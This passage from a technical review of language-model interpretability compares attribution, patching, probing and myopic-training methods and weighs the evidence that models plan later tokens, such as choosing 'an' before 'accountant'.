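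The interventions also somewhat favored the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues usually chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations before the output changed much.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases, including a couplet whose rhyme Claude seems to plan in advance, come from these successes. So a graph with no sign of planning is weak evidence that the model did not plan.

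### Circuits built from neurons

Some of these problems come from the transcoder, which must be trained separately and never fits perfectly. In 2026, several researchers returned to the model's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons were wrong to use the output of the feed-forward layer, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' activations before that matrix made circuits about 100 times smaller.

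They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, choosing neurons by relevance patching. Setting all but about 200 neurons to their average activations preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form, and setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it. Features from sparse autoencoders gave circuits of about the same size.

This was a simple task, and the comparison did not include cross-layer transcoders, which Ameisen and colleagues had found clearly better than neurons. Arora and colleagues object that the earlier test discarded weakly active neurons and never tried the same gradient-based tracing on all neurons.

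They also repeated the Dallas example in the chat version of the model. They used tracing to select 257 neurons, then picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups like those in Claude, and steering five of the groups changed the top answer in the expected way. On most of 50 similar questions, steering a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, automates the grouping and description of neurons.

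Neurons remove the transcoder's errors, but this method still freezes attention, so it has the same gap between what moved and why.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, but some had several unrelated roles. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. Predicting the neuron's strong activations token by token was harder. Replacing the real values with the predicted ones undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

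## How well the methods agree when tested on the same cases

Attention weights, gradients, patching and attribution graphs often identify different parts of the same text as influential. To choose between them, researchers remove the parts a method ranks highest, check whether its scores predict the effect of random removals, or see whether it finds a mechanism that someone planted in the model.

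### Scoring by removal

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, remove tokens by setting their vectors to zero. Removing the top-ranked tokens should make the correct next word much less likely, and keeping only those tokens should leave it likely. They plot the word's probability against the number of top-ranked tokens removed, then against the number kept, and subtract the area under the first curve from the area under the second.

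In the toy model, gradient times input ranks position 1 first, while rollout ranks position 3 first. Setting the input to zero lowers the output by 0.79 at position 1 and by 0.48 at position 3, so gradient times input does better on this test.

The linear datamodeling score, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues used to test AT2, evaluates all of a method's scores instead of just the highest. It is the rank correlation between the summed scores of the sources that remain after random sets are removed and the actual probabilities. On the eight possible combinations of the toy model's three inputs, gradient times input predicts every output exactly and scores 1. Rollout scores 0.86, partly because it predicts a higher output from inputs 2 and 3 (true output 0.80) than from inputs 1 and 3 (true output 1.27).

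Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, apply the keeping test to a model's components. They keep the highest-ranked attention heads and feed-forward layers, or the connections between them, and give everything else the values from a second prompt with a different answer. The faithfulness of the circuit C that remains is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

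where m is the difference between the logits of the two answers, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. They measure f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it. The area under this curve, called CPR, rewards finding components that help the right answer. The area between the curve and 1, called CMD, is smallest when the circuit behaves like the full model, including the parts that hurt the answer.

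### What removal tests favor

These tests define importance as the effect of removal, which gives an advantage to methods that, like AT2, measure or estimate that effect.

*MIB* tested two versions of attribution patching for connections on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. In GPT-2, the version that used the benchmark's own second prompts had a CMD of 0.03 (0 is best), while the version that used average activations had a CMD of 0.29. Mueller and colleagues expected this gap because the first version resembles the evaluation. But they also trained a model with a known circuit for the same task, and there the version with average activations was slightly better at picking out the true connections. This suggests that part of the first version's lead in GPT-2 came from its resemblance to the evaluation.

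The spread of a method's scores can also affect its test results. Some tests remove each token with a probability that depends on its score, so two methods that rank tokens identically may leave different amounts of text in place. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* rescales the scores so that the same expected amount of text remains for every method.

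Ordinary trained models have no known correct circuit to check a method against. Researchers often use the circuit found by hand for the names task, but *InterpBench* (2024) points out that nobody knows whether it is correct. *InterpBench* instead supplies 86 small transformers trained to implement known circuits. These circuits may be simpler than anything a model learns by itself, so failing to find them counts against a method, but a method that finds them may still fail on an ordinary model.

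### Results for tokens

Jantsch and colleagues compared methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the differences between the two areas, where higher is better:

| Method | Factual statements | Questions about a paragraph | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Mean attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
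| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The paper's own method performed best. It carries the output vector of the correct word backward through the network, much as AttnLRP does. Mean attention beat all three gradient methods on every task, despite its poor results in some other models. Integrated gradients did much better than gradient times input on these tasks, whereas Liu and colleagues found it no better on LAMBADA for any of the three models shown earlier. Both tests set token vectors to zero, so the order of these two methods seems to depend on the task or the model.

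*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compares attributions on 60 cases where a model failed. AttnLRP and CP-LRP, a related method, did about equally well. In one case where the prompt banned commas, both gave more weight to the ban than gradients did.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested attribution methods on models whose decision rules they knew. They trained 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer yes or no after reading ten fields, such as a car's brand and color. Each copy followed a hidden decision tree that used between one and four of the fields. Another language model, GPT-5.1, was then asked to state the rule, given ten of the copy's answers and the output of one attribution method. The F1 score compares the fields in the stated rule with those in the real one, and 100 is a perfect match.

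For copies that had not learned to explain themselves, the score was 61.6 with no attribution method, 73.6 with gradients and 78.4 with relevance patching. Circuit tracing, which produces attribution graphs, did not help, scoring 60.2. A simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten answers scored 68.0 without using the model's internals, although it had an advantage because it searched only trees and the rule was a tree.

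GPT-5.1 may have misread some of the outputs, so Zhong and colleagues also examined several methods' scores directly. Whether a field belonged to the rule explained an additional 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores and 19% for gradients, but only 2% for the logit lens, whose scores depended mostly on which field was being scored. The lens showed that the model represented a field, but not whether the model used it to decide. Zhong and colleagues did not report this analysis for circuit tracing, so circuit tracing's low score could still come partly from how they presented the graphs.

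### Results for components

In *MIB*, attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall. Exact patching of one connection at a time had the best score for GPT-2 on the names task but did badly for Qwen-2.5. Its CMD (lower is better) for Qwen-2.5 was 0.49, compared with 0.15 for attribution patching, 0.02 for the version with integrated gradients and 0.72 for random scores. In the model with the planted circuit, exact patching ranked true connections above false ones less often than random scores did.

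Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of this. They also note that the effects of removing single connections may not predict the effect of removing many together, as in the capped toy model. On the transformers in *InterpBench*, a patching method called ACDC did about as well as attribution patching with integrated gradients. ACDC leaves out each connection it rejects, so its later tests take earlier removals into account.

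Researchers who later competed on the benchmark did well by combining methods and by discarding components with unstable effects, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn the ranking directly. Every component gets a score. At each training step, the method picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components, replaces the rest with their values from a second prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. These are CPR results for whole attention heads and feed-forward layers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

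| Method | Subject-verb agreement (mean of four tasks) | Addition | Science questions (ARC-Easy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Gradient times input | 1.18 | 0.14 | 1.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| AttnLRP | 1.17 | 1.19 | 0.99 |
| Node Pruning, an older learned mask | 1.07 | 1.30 | 1.71 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 1.37 | 1.89 | 3.29 |

Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out components favoring the wrong answer may do better than the full model. On agreement, the gradient methods are nearly equal. On addition and the three other arithmetic tasks (months, weekdays and hours), gradient times input falls to the level of random order, probably because it takes the gradient at only one point. On *MIB*'s own addition task, integrated gradients scored 0.48 with five points along the path and 1.22 with ten, and thirty brought no further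 gain.

Matryoshka Attribution trains on the same logit difference that CPR measures, so its lead partly reflects being optimized for that metric. Arora and colleagues also describe two flaws in CPR. Very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can hide poor faithfulness at others, and large circuits account for most of the area under the faithfulness curve. A random ordering scores about 0.25 only because faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it. Arora and colleagues therefore added a compactness measure, which checks whether the right answer still scores higher than the wrong one and gives small circuits more weight.

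CPR and compactness can rank the methods differently. When the methods scored each feed-forward neuron separately at each token, Matryoshka Attribution had a CPR of 5.52 on addition, against 0.99 for integrated gradients, but integrated gradients had the higher compactness, 0.51 against 0.46. Gradient times input no longer collapsed on CPR, scoring 1.00, but its compactness was only 0.27.

Exact patching of single components again did worse than one might expect. Across the original *MIB* tasks, ranking components by the effect of corrupting them trailed Matryoshka Attribution by 0.92 points of CPR. Ranking them by the effect of restoring them trailed by 1.78 points, almost the same as random order (1.79). Restoring would do this poorly if most components helped only when others were also working.

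### Components are not positions

Apart from the tests on neurons, these component results give each head, layer or connection one score for the whole text, so a method could do well without identifying any important position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) criticizes this practice and scores each connection separately at each position. To compare prompts of different lengths, it labels spans that play the same role in each prompt. Its circuits had a better trade-off between size and faithfulness than earlier ones.

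Adding scores over positions can also hide effects. If a connection adds 3 to the answer's score at one position and subtracts 2 at another, its total is only 1. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that 7% to 13% of the total attribution cancels this way in five models.

The token tests score positions only at the input. A planning site is a position and a layer, and the test on neurons at each token comes closest to scoring such sites. That test covers only grammatical agreement and arithmetic, where the answer is the next token.

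### Cost

A prompt of 1,000 tokens in a 40-layer model has 40,000 sites, so patching each one takes 40,000 forward passes. Reusing the unchanged layers below each patch would save roughly half of the work. Timings by Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a backward pass takes about four times as long as a forward pass. At that ratio, the two forward passes and one backward pass of attribution patching take about as long as six forward passes, and the full 40,000 passes take more than 6,000 times as long. Integrated gradients with ten points takes about as long as 50 forward passes.

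The measured gap in running time widens as texts get longer. On short factual statements, Jantsch and colleagues needed 5 seconds for their method and 15 seconds for activation patching. On questions with a paragraph of context, they needed 129 seconds for their method and 5,371 seconds for activation patching.

Some methods, such as AT2, need a lot of computation for training but little for each text afterward. Fitting a separate model to each text takes at least 32 forward passes, so AT2, with its 64,000 training passes, uses less computation overall after about 2,000 texts.

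### Screening and confirming

To save compute, researchers commonly rank all the sites with a gradient method, then patch only the top ones. This works if the gradient method roughly identifies the sites with the largest effects. Jantsch and colleagues compared their scores with exact patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the names task. The rank correlation was only 0.39, but about 900 of the heads had almost no effect, so their order was mostly noise. Among the heads that did have an effect, the correlation was 0.905, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads.

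With 40,000 sites, a researcher might corrupt and restore the top 200, which takes 400 runs. Patching some low-ranked sites as well can reveal effects that saturation has hidden. If she corrupts 300 of them at random and none matters, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rest matter individually, though that could still be almost 400 sites. For arithmetic, integrated gradients or AttnLRP is a safer first screen than gradient times input.

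| Method | Question it answers | Cost | Main way of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Where did each head read from? | No extra passes | A large weight may carry almost nothing |
| Gradient times input, attribution patching | How would a small change at each site affect the output? | One or two forward passes, one backward | Misses saturated effects |
| Integrated gradients | How much does each site contribute between a baseline and the input? | About ten forward and ten backward passes | Depends on the baseline |
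| Layer-wise relevance propagation | How does the output's score divide among earlier states? | One forward and one backward pass | A share may not match the effect of removal |
| Activation patching | Does replacing this state change the output? | One forward pass per site | Misses effects that need several sites |
| Path patching, attention knockout | Does the influence take this route? | One or two forward passes per route | Information may take another route |
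| Attribution graph | Which features contributed to which? | A backward pass per node, plus training the transcoder | Does not explain where heads attend |
| Learned mask | Which components are enough to keep the answer? | Hundreds or thousands of training steps per task | May fit the test without showing what the model relies on |
| Probe | Is the information readable here? | One forward pass per text, plus training | The model may not use the information |
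| Regenerating the text | How does a change affect what the model goes on to write? | Many full generations | Sampling noise, and no separation of internal and written routes |

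## Evidence from probes and altered training that models prepare for later tokens

Training scores a language model at each position on the probability it gave to the next token. A state at position 5 can still hold information that helps only at position 12, because attention makes the score at position 12 depend on that earlier state.

### Why next-token training can produce preparation

In training, the model reads an existing text and predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss ℓ(j) at position j is the negative log-probability of the token that follows. Since position j attends to earlier positions, ℓ(j) has a gradient with respect to the states at those positions as well as at j. In the toy model, the output at position 3 rises by 0.35 for each unit added to the layer 1 state at position 2. If the output at position 3 is too low, training pushes the weights to make the state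 at position 2 larger, whether or not this improves the prediction at position 2.

Wu and colleagues write the whole training signal as

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓ(j)/∂θ(i), summed over all j ≥ i

where θ(i) stands for the weights as position i uses them. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so the derivation treats each position's copy as separate and then adds the results. The terms with j = i train a position to predict its own next token. The terms with j > i train it to help later positions. Because the training text is fixed, this signal travels only by the internal route.

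Next-token training can therefore teach a model to prepare for later tokens, but an earlier state's usefulness to later positions does not prove that the model prepared it for them. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something at position 5 because later positions will need it, even though the computation doesn't help predict the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best predict the next token at position 5 also happen to be the ones later positions need. Later positions may rely on the state equally in both cases.

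### Myopic training

Wu and colleagues measured how much the terms with j > i matter by removing them. In myopic training, later positions attend to earlier states as usual, but the gradient calculation treats those states as constants. For example, position 12 can learn to use the state at position 5, but the loss at position 12 doesn't train position 5 to produce a more useful state. The resulting increase in loss is called the myopia gap.

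They first tried this on an artificial task that calls for pre-caching. Each position receives a random number x. The model usually has to return x itself, but with probability p it must return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. A two-layer model would struggle to compute ten sines in one layer. It does better if each position computes its own sine in layer 1 and layer 2 adds them up, although the sine is useless at the position that computes it. A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26 on this scale:

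| | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Loss, myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The ordinary model learned to compute the sines in advance even at p = 0.01, where there is about a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine. Linear probes could read each position's sine from its state after layer 1. The probes could not have computed the sine from x, because sin(10x) has almost no linear relation to x.

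The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model got about 94% of the benefit of earlier text. For a model of this size, breadcrumbs explain most of what later positions use. The myopic model was slightly better for the first few tokens of a passage, where there is little earlier text, and worse after that.

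The difference was larger for multiplication. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model got 99% of the answers right and the myopic model got 26%. Wu and colleagues also padded five-digit numbers with extra zeros. Predicting a zero takes almost no work, which leaves those positions free for other computation. Padding raised the ordinary model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers to 99% but cut the myopic model's from 39% to 5%. The extra length apparently made it harder for the myopic model to find the relevant digits, and its training didn't reward using the spare positions to help predict later tokens.

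They also fine-tuned open Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upward, the myopia gap grew with size. These models had already undergone ordinary training, so the gap may partly measure how hard it is to undo pre-caching. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, too short to reveal preparation over longer distances. All of these models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the trend with size is more informative than the small gap in GPT-2.

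### A third source: circuit sharing

A transformer can also compute a feature at a position where it helps predict neither the next token nor any later one. Suppose a feature helps to predict the next token at position 40. Training produces weights that compute it, and the model applies the same weights at position 10. The feature may then be readable at position 10 even if computing it there doesn't improve any prediction. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing, which myopic training does not prevent.

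They separate it from pre-caching and from direct learning, in which a feature develops because it helps with the immediate next token. For a state at position i and layer k, they calculate the gradient of each loss twice, once normally and once with that state treated as a constant (marked * here):

direct = ∇ℓ(i) − ∇ℓ*(i)

pre-cached = Σⱼ [∇ℓ(j) − ∇ℓ*(j)], summed over j > i

shared = Σⱼ ∇ℓ*(j), summed over all j

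The three parts add up exactly to the full gradient. To measure each part's influence on a feature, Rofin and colleagues train a model, find the feature's direction with a linear probe, and then repeat the training run with the same starting weights and data order. At every step of the second run, they calculate how far each part moves the feature toward its final value.

They checked the idea on two toy tasks. In the harder one, the model reads ten random tokens and must then write the token that most often followed "A". To do this, each of the first ten positions has to record whether the token before it was "A", which does not help to predict a random token. Models with ordinary training were right at least 99% of the time and myopic ones 76%. The record was least readable in models without pre-caching or circuit sharing. (To remove sharing, the researchers gave the two halves of the sequence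 separate weights.)

They then turned to OthelloGPT, a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier work had found that such models represent the board, but not very reliably. Rofin and colleagues counted a square as useful for the next token if flipping the piece on it would change the set of legal moves. These are the 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each part of the gradient:

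| Part of the gradient | Squares useful for the next token | Other squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that did not affect the next move, direct learning had no clear influence. Pre-caching and sharing both had a positive influence, and sharing probably contributed more. The model can therefore hold information about a square that will matter later without having learned to store it for that purpose. These results come from a single training run and cover 16 central squares at every fourth position.

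On a set of simple children's stories, a four-layer model had a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. That gap is six times the one in GPT-2, although the model is much smaller, so size cannot be the only factor. The stories are also a different kind of text from GPT-2's, and the training run was short. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles worked about as well on the myopic models as on the ordinary ones, and these features came mainly from direct learning. A feature for a token's position in the story depended more on pre-caching in the middle layers.

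Repeating the whole training run is too expensive for a large model. For Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues removed one feature at a time at a single position and calculated

Q = total change in the later predictions / change in the next prediction

They obtained this ratio for 14,565 features. It was 0.011 for a feature that responds to the article "An" and about 13,700 for one that responds to class and method definitions in code. Features with very high or very low ratios were more likely than others to concern code or the structure of the text.

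Rofin and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from a single state. At every distance, the maps drew mainly on features with a low Q, whereas maps that depended on pre-cached information should draw mainly on features with a high Q. In general text, a probe that predicts later tokens therefore seems to get most of its information from features that help predict the next token, as the breadcrumbs hypothesis predicts. This is a trend across thousands of features, so a few could still encode plans.

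### Reading later text from one state

Most studies of whether a model prepares for later tokens train a probe on the model's hidden states, without retraining the model, and measure how well the probe predicts what the model writes later. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) did this in *Future Lens* for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They predicted tokens beyond the next one with more than 48% accuracy from a single hidden state at some layers.

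Probe accuracy falls quickly as the predicted token gets further away. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested predictions up to eight tokens ahead in written reasoning. The probe's top five predictions included the right token more than half the time only for the next two tokens. Accuracy fell most steeply on tasks that depend on factual knowledge and the meaning of the text.

Topics can be decoded further ahead than exact words. In *ParaScopes* (2025), a linear decoder often recovered the subject of the next paragraph from the state of Llama 3.2 3B at the preceding paragraph break. A second decoder, which generates a continuation, was less consistent but sometimes recovered details. The information was comparable to seeing the next 5 to 10 tokens, and it appeared sharply at the break, mainly at 60% to 80% of the model's depth. Attempts to decode an outline of the longer text gave weak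 results.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, used probes at the position just before generation to predict properties of the whole response, such as its length. They define response planning as a probe predicting such a property better than a trivial guess. In one test, the model continues a story with a new animal, and the probe predicts which animal. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, repeated this test with the four most common animals. For Llama-3-8B, the probe had an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first, where guessing would score about 0.25. It scored below 0.5 for several Qwen3 models. Other researchers have used probes to read a model's decision before it writes out its reasoning.

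### Measuring shared information

A probe may learn to work out an answer that the state does not contain in any direct form. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoid training a probe on the later text. They compress the model's states before it starts writing into one of a limited number of codes, and compress its final state at each later position in the same way. They then count how often each pair of codes occurs together and calculate the mutual information

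I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where a and b are the codes. The result is zero if knowing one code reveals nothing about the other. They compare values only within an experiment, and they state that mutual information is not a direct measure of planning.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models on several kinds of sequence. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the information about later states fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token. It did not do so on path-finding problems, where the prompt lists the links of a network and the model must write a route between two fixed nodes. For short routes, which have two intermediate nodes, the early states shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backward from the goal, or that the second node may be easier to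 determine.

Each network also had a second valid route and a decoy that did not reach the goal. When the model wrote one valid route, its earlier states shared 7.60 times as much information with the other valid route as with the decoy. For longer routes the ratio was 1.45, and the model found a valid route 60% of the time instead of 92%. The routes had no intermediate nodes in common, so overlap cannot explain the ratio.

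### The counting-sequence objection

Hanna and Ameisen argue that this kind of evidence doesn't establish that a model plans. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict from its state at "6" that the third number ahead will be 12. The model only has to add 2 at each step, so it never needs to represent 12 in advance, and the probe can learn to add 6 by itself. Later tokens are even easier to predict when a model repeats the same token forever.

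This is a pure case of breadcrumbs, since the information that determines the next number also determines all the later ones. The objection implies that successful decoding is not evidence of a plan, though the model may still have one. A probe that decodes a future word provides evidence of planning only if it is more accurate than the text so far would already allow.

The objection applies strongly to an experiment by Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to keep guessing the heights of random British adults. Each model wrote 69 sequences of 60 guesses, each from a different starting height. Yan and colleagues used the model's state at each comma to predict the third guess ahead. The share of variance explained rose along the sequence, to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1 for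 Qwen. They propose that a human-written prompt is slightly unfamiliar to the model, so the model's first plan is unreliable, and that the plan settles as the model's own text accumulates.

But the models always chose the most likely next token, which tends to produce repetition. If a sequence settled into a loop of three heights, the third guess ahead would equal the latest one, and a state that recorded only the latest guess would be enough to predict it perfectly. The paper does not describe a check for such loops or a test on sequences left out of the fit. Such a test matters because overfitting is a risk when each fit has 69 examples and about 4,000 numbers per state.

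Their second experiment compares only outputs. The models received 64 numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and continued the series. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, but its output averaged 9.4 after it had generated a series of numbers. This shows that the first outputs can be biased and the bias can shrink, but both could happen without any stored plan.

Predictability also affects comparisons between models. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that probes could predict the next few tokens more accurately in a version of Llama 2 7B trained with human feedback than in the original. The paper describes such models as writing from an "implicit blueprint". But text from models trained with human feedback is also much more uniform. When Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to the same prompt from such a model, the most common ten-word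 sequence appeared in about 60 of them on average. Probes on the original model's states also predicted the trained model's text better than probes on the trained model's states predicted the original's text. The original model did not write the trained model's text, so its states could hardly have contained the plan for it. Li and colleagues themselves say that the trained model's later tokens are easier to predict because it generates more predictable text.

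In the animal test, a probe's success could come from cues in the prompt rather than from a choice the model has already made. The state at the pre-generation position depends only on the prompt, so anything a probe decodes there is a function of the prompt. If a story opens beside a pond, a frog is more likely whether or not the model has chosen one. If repeated sampling from the same prompt gives a frog in one answer and a duck in another, the state cannot have determined the choice, because it was identical both times.

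Path-finding is the hardest case to dismiss this way. A model must use the goal to reliably choose a first step that leads there, whereas it can count without using information about where the sequence is going. The path-finding model's success on short routes is therefore some evidence of looking ahead, even without the measurements. The shared information alone is weaker evidence, since the prompt lists all the links and the states may only record them.

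### Controls that would answer it

One control is to predict the later text without the model's states. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tested whether a model represents the path it does not take in a simple rule-based world, using a criterion for success set in advance. The probe correctly identified the unchosen path in both members of a pair 2.0% of the time, while a baseline that used only the text and the observed choice did so 19.5% of the time. Without the baseline, a higher probe score might have looked like evidence of foresight.

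A follow-up experiment exposed another shortcut. If a probe can tell which option the model chose, it can find the unchosen one by elimination. Sion therefore built matched pairs of worlds in which the model made the same choice, but a different unchosen option led onward. The internal vectors for the two unchosen options were the same in both worlds, so a decoder that saw only those vectors and the choice had to give the same answer for both and could be right at most half the time. A decoder that also saw the model's pre-output state was right 52.1% of the time, not distinguishable from chance. Sion notes that this shows only that one method failed on one set of tasks, so the model may still have represented the path.

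Probing ordinary text for planning requires a comparison with positions where the model has no reason to plan. If later words are just as readable there, the readout probably reflects a normal property of text rather than planning. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applies the Future Lens method where a model chooses between "a" and "an", then repeats it at randomly selected tokens. Ma and Rui likewise ran their couplet probes on general text.

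A myopically trained model can serve as a further control. If a probe predicts later words equally well from this model and an ordinary one, pre-caching is not needed to explain the probe's success. The two models would have to write equally predictable text, or the comparison would have the same problem as comparing the two versions of Llama.

These controls all test what a probe can read from a state, but finding out whether the state affects the model's output requires changing it. Hanna and Ameisen paired each prompt in the animal test with a second prompt that led to a different animal. While the model ran on the first prompt, they replaced its states at the last position, in every layer, with those from the second. If the information that the probe reads there determines the animal, the model should switch to the second prompt's animal. They cite this experiment as evidence against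 treating a successful probe as proof of planning.

A state may cause a later word without helping to produce the words that lead up to it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the state at "Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may prevent the model from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so there is no backward planning unless the representation of "Austin" also helps to produce "is".

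Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turned similar requirements into a test in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. A feature at an earlier token must promote the later word. Suppressing that feature must also change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later word from the output. A model that is only counting by twos should fail the test, because it should still write 8, 10 and 12 when the feature for "12" is suppressed at the token "6". They do not classify cases where the later word already appears in the prompt, since the feature might just reflect that earlier occurrence.

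By this test, Gemma-2-2B planned on some programming problems and improvised on others. In one case of planning, it sorted a list by the second item of each entry, which requires the index "1" near the end of the line. A feature that promoted "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that leads to the sorting instruction. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never wrote "1".

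However, closing the bracket instead of writing the comma can by itself satisfy all of the requirements about suppression, because "1" then has no place in the rest of the line. The feature might have promoted the comma for a reason unrelated to the "1". Forcing the model to write the comma after suppressing the feature would help to test this, because it would show whether the feature still affects the "1" when the text in between stays the same.

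## Interventions on a word planned one step ahead

Hanna and Ameisen define planning by two conditions. A model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that

1. causes the model to write that word at some point after the next token (forward planning), and
2. causes the model to write words before it that make it fit (backward planning).

The second condition excludes cases like "The capital of Texas is Austin". With the first condition alone, almost any fact that a model recalls one token early would count as a plan.

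The animal test from the previous section fails even the first condition. When Hanna and Ameisen swapped in the states from a second prompt, the story switched to the second prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases for every model. Usually the animal did not change. The words leading up to it also tended to be generic. For example, "a small, curious" could describe a duck as easily as a fox.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

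English articles make a better test, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the next word, which the model has not yet written. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right article is "an" only because "accountant" comes next.

Hanna and Ameisen used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an". Each prompt began with a completed example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", so that the model would continue with an article. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each article, they measured recall, which is how often the model's top prediction was that article when the prompt called for it. Recall of "a" was above 0.8 at every size. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always predicted "a", so their recall of "an" was zero. Recall of "an" rose through the 4B and 8B models and exceeded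 0.8 at 14B.

Only some of these failures occurred because the model didn't know the noun. When given the correct article, models with more than 4B parameters wrote the intended noun more than 80% of the time, and smaller models did moderately well. The best models still wrote it 30% to 40% of the time after the wrong article, producing phrases like "a accountant".

*We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (2023) found a similar preference for "a" in GPT-2 Large. In a sample of 10 million tokens, "an" occurred 12,000 times but was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times. Some of this gap is reasonable, since "a" is the better guess whenever the next noun is uncertain. The post also compared a prompt about picking fruit from an apple tree with one about a lemon tree. Restoring a single neuron in layer 31 recovered half of the difference between the logits of "an" and "a". The neuron promotes "an",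 but the post did not explain how "apple" leads to its activation.

### Features for the planned noun

Hanna and Ameisen used attribution graphs to look for the missing steps. In the 14B model's graph, features for "accountant" are already active at "is". They strengthen features that raise the probability of "an".

To test this on many prompts, they identified planning features automatically, counting any feature that was active at the last position of the prompt and either promoted the planned noun or responded strongly to texts containing it. They set these features to zero on prompts the model had answered correctly and multiplied them by five on prompts it had got wrong. Zeroing lowered the probability of the correct article and amplifying raised it, but almost only when the correct article was "an". Amplifying randomly chosen features did not help.

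The difference arises because "a" is the default. If the model loses its information about the noun, it writes "a", which is still correct before "teacher". The noun's influence is visible only when the noun requires "an". By the strict definition, a model that writes "a teacher" is not planning backward, even if a "teacher" feature is active, because it would have written "a" without that feature.

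Amplification also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which often chose the wrong article. On "an" prompts, these models had many active planning features when they were right and notably fewer when they were wrong. The two smallest models rarely had any, and the 14B model had many in both cases. The 4B and 8B models thus seem to have the connection from noun to article but often fail to activate the noun strongly enough. However, amplification raised the features to five times their usual activation, so the recovery shows that the connection exists but not how much it normally contributes.

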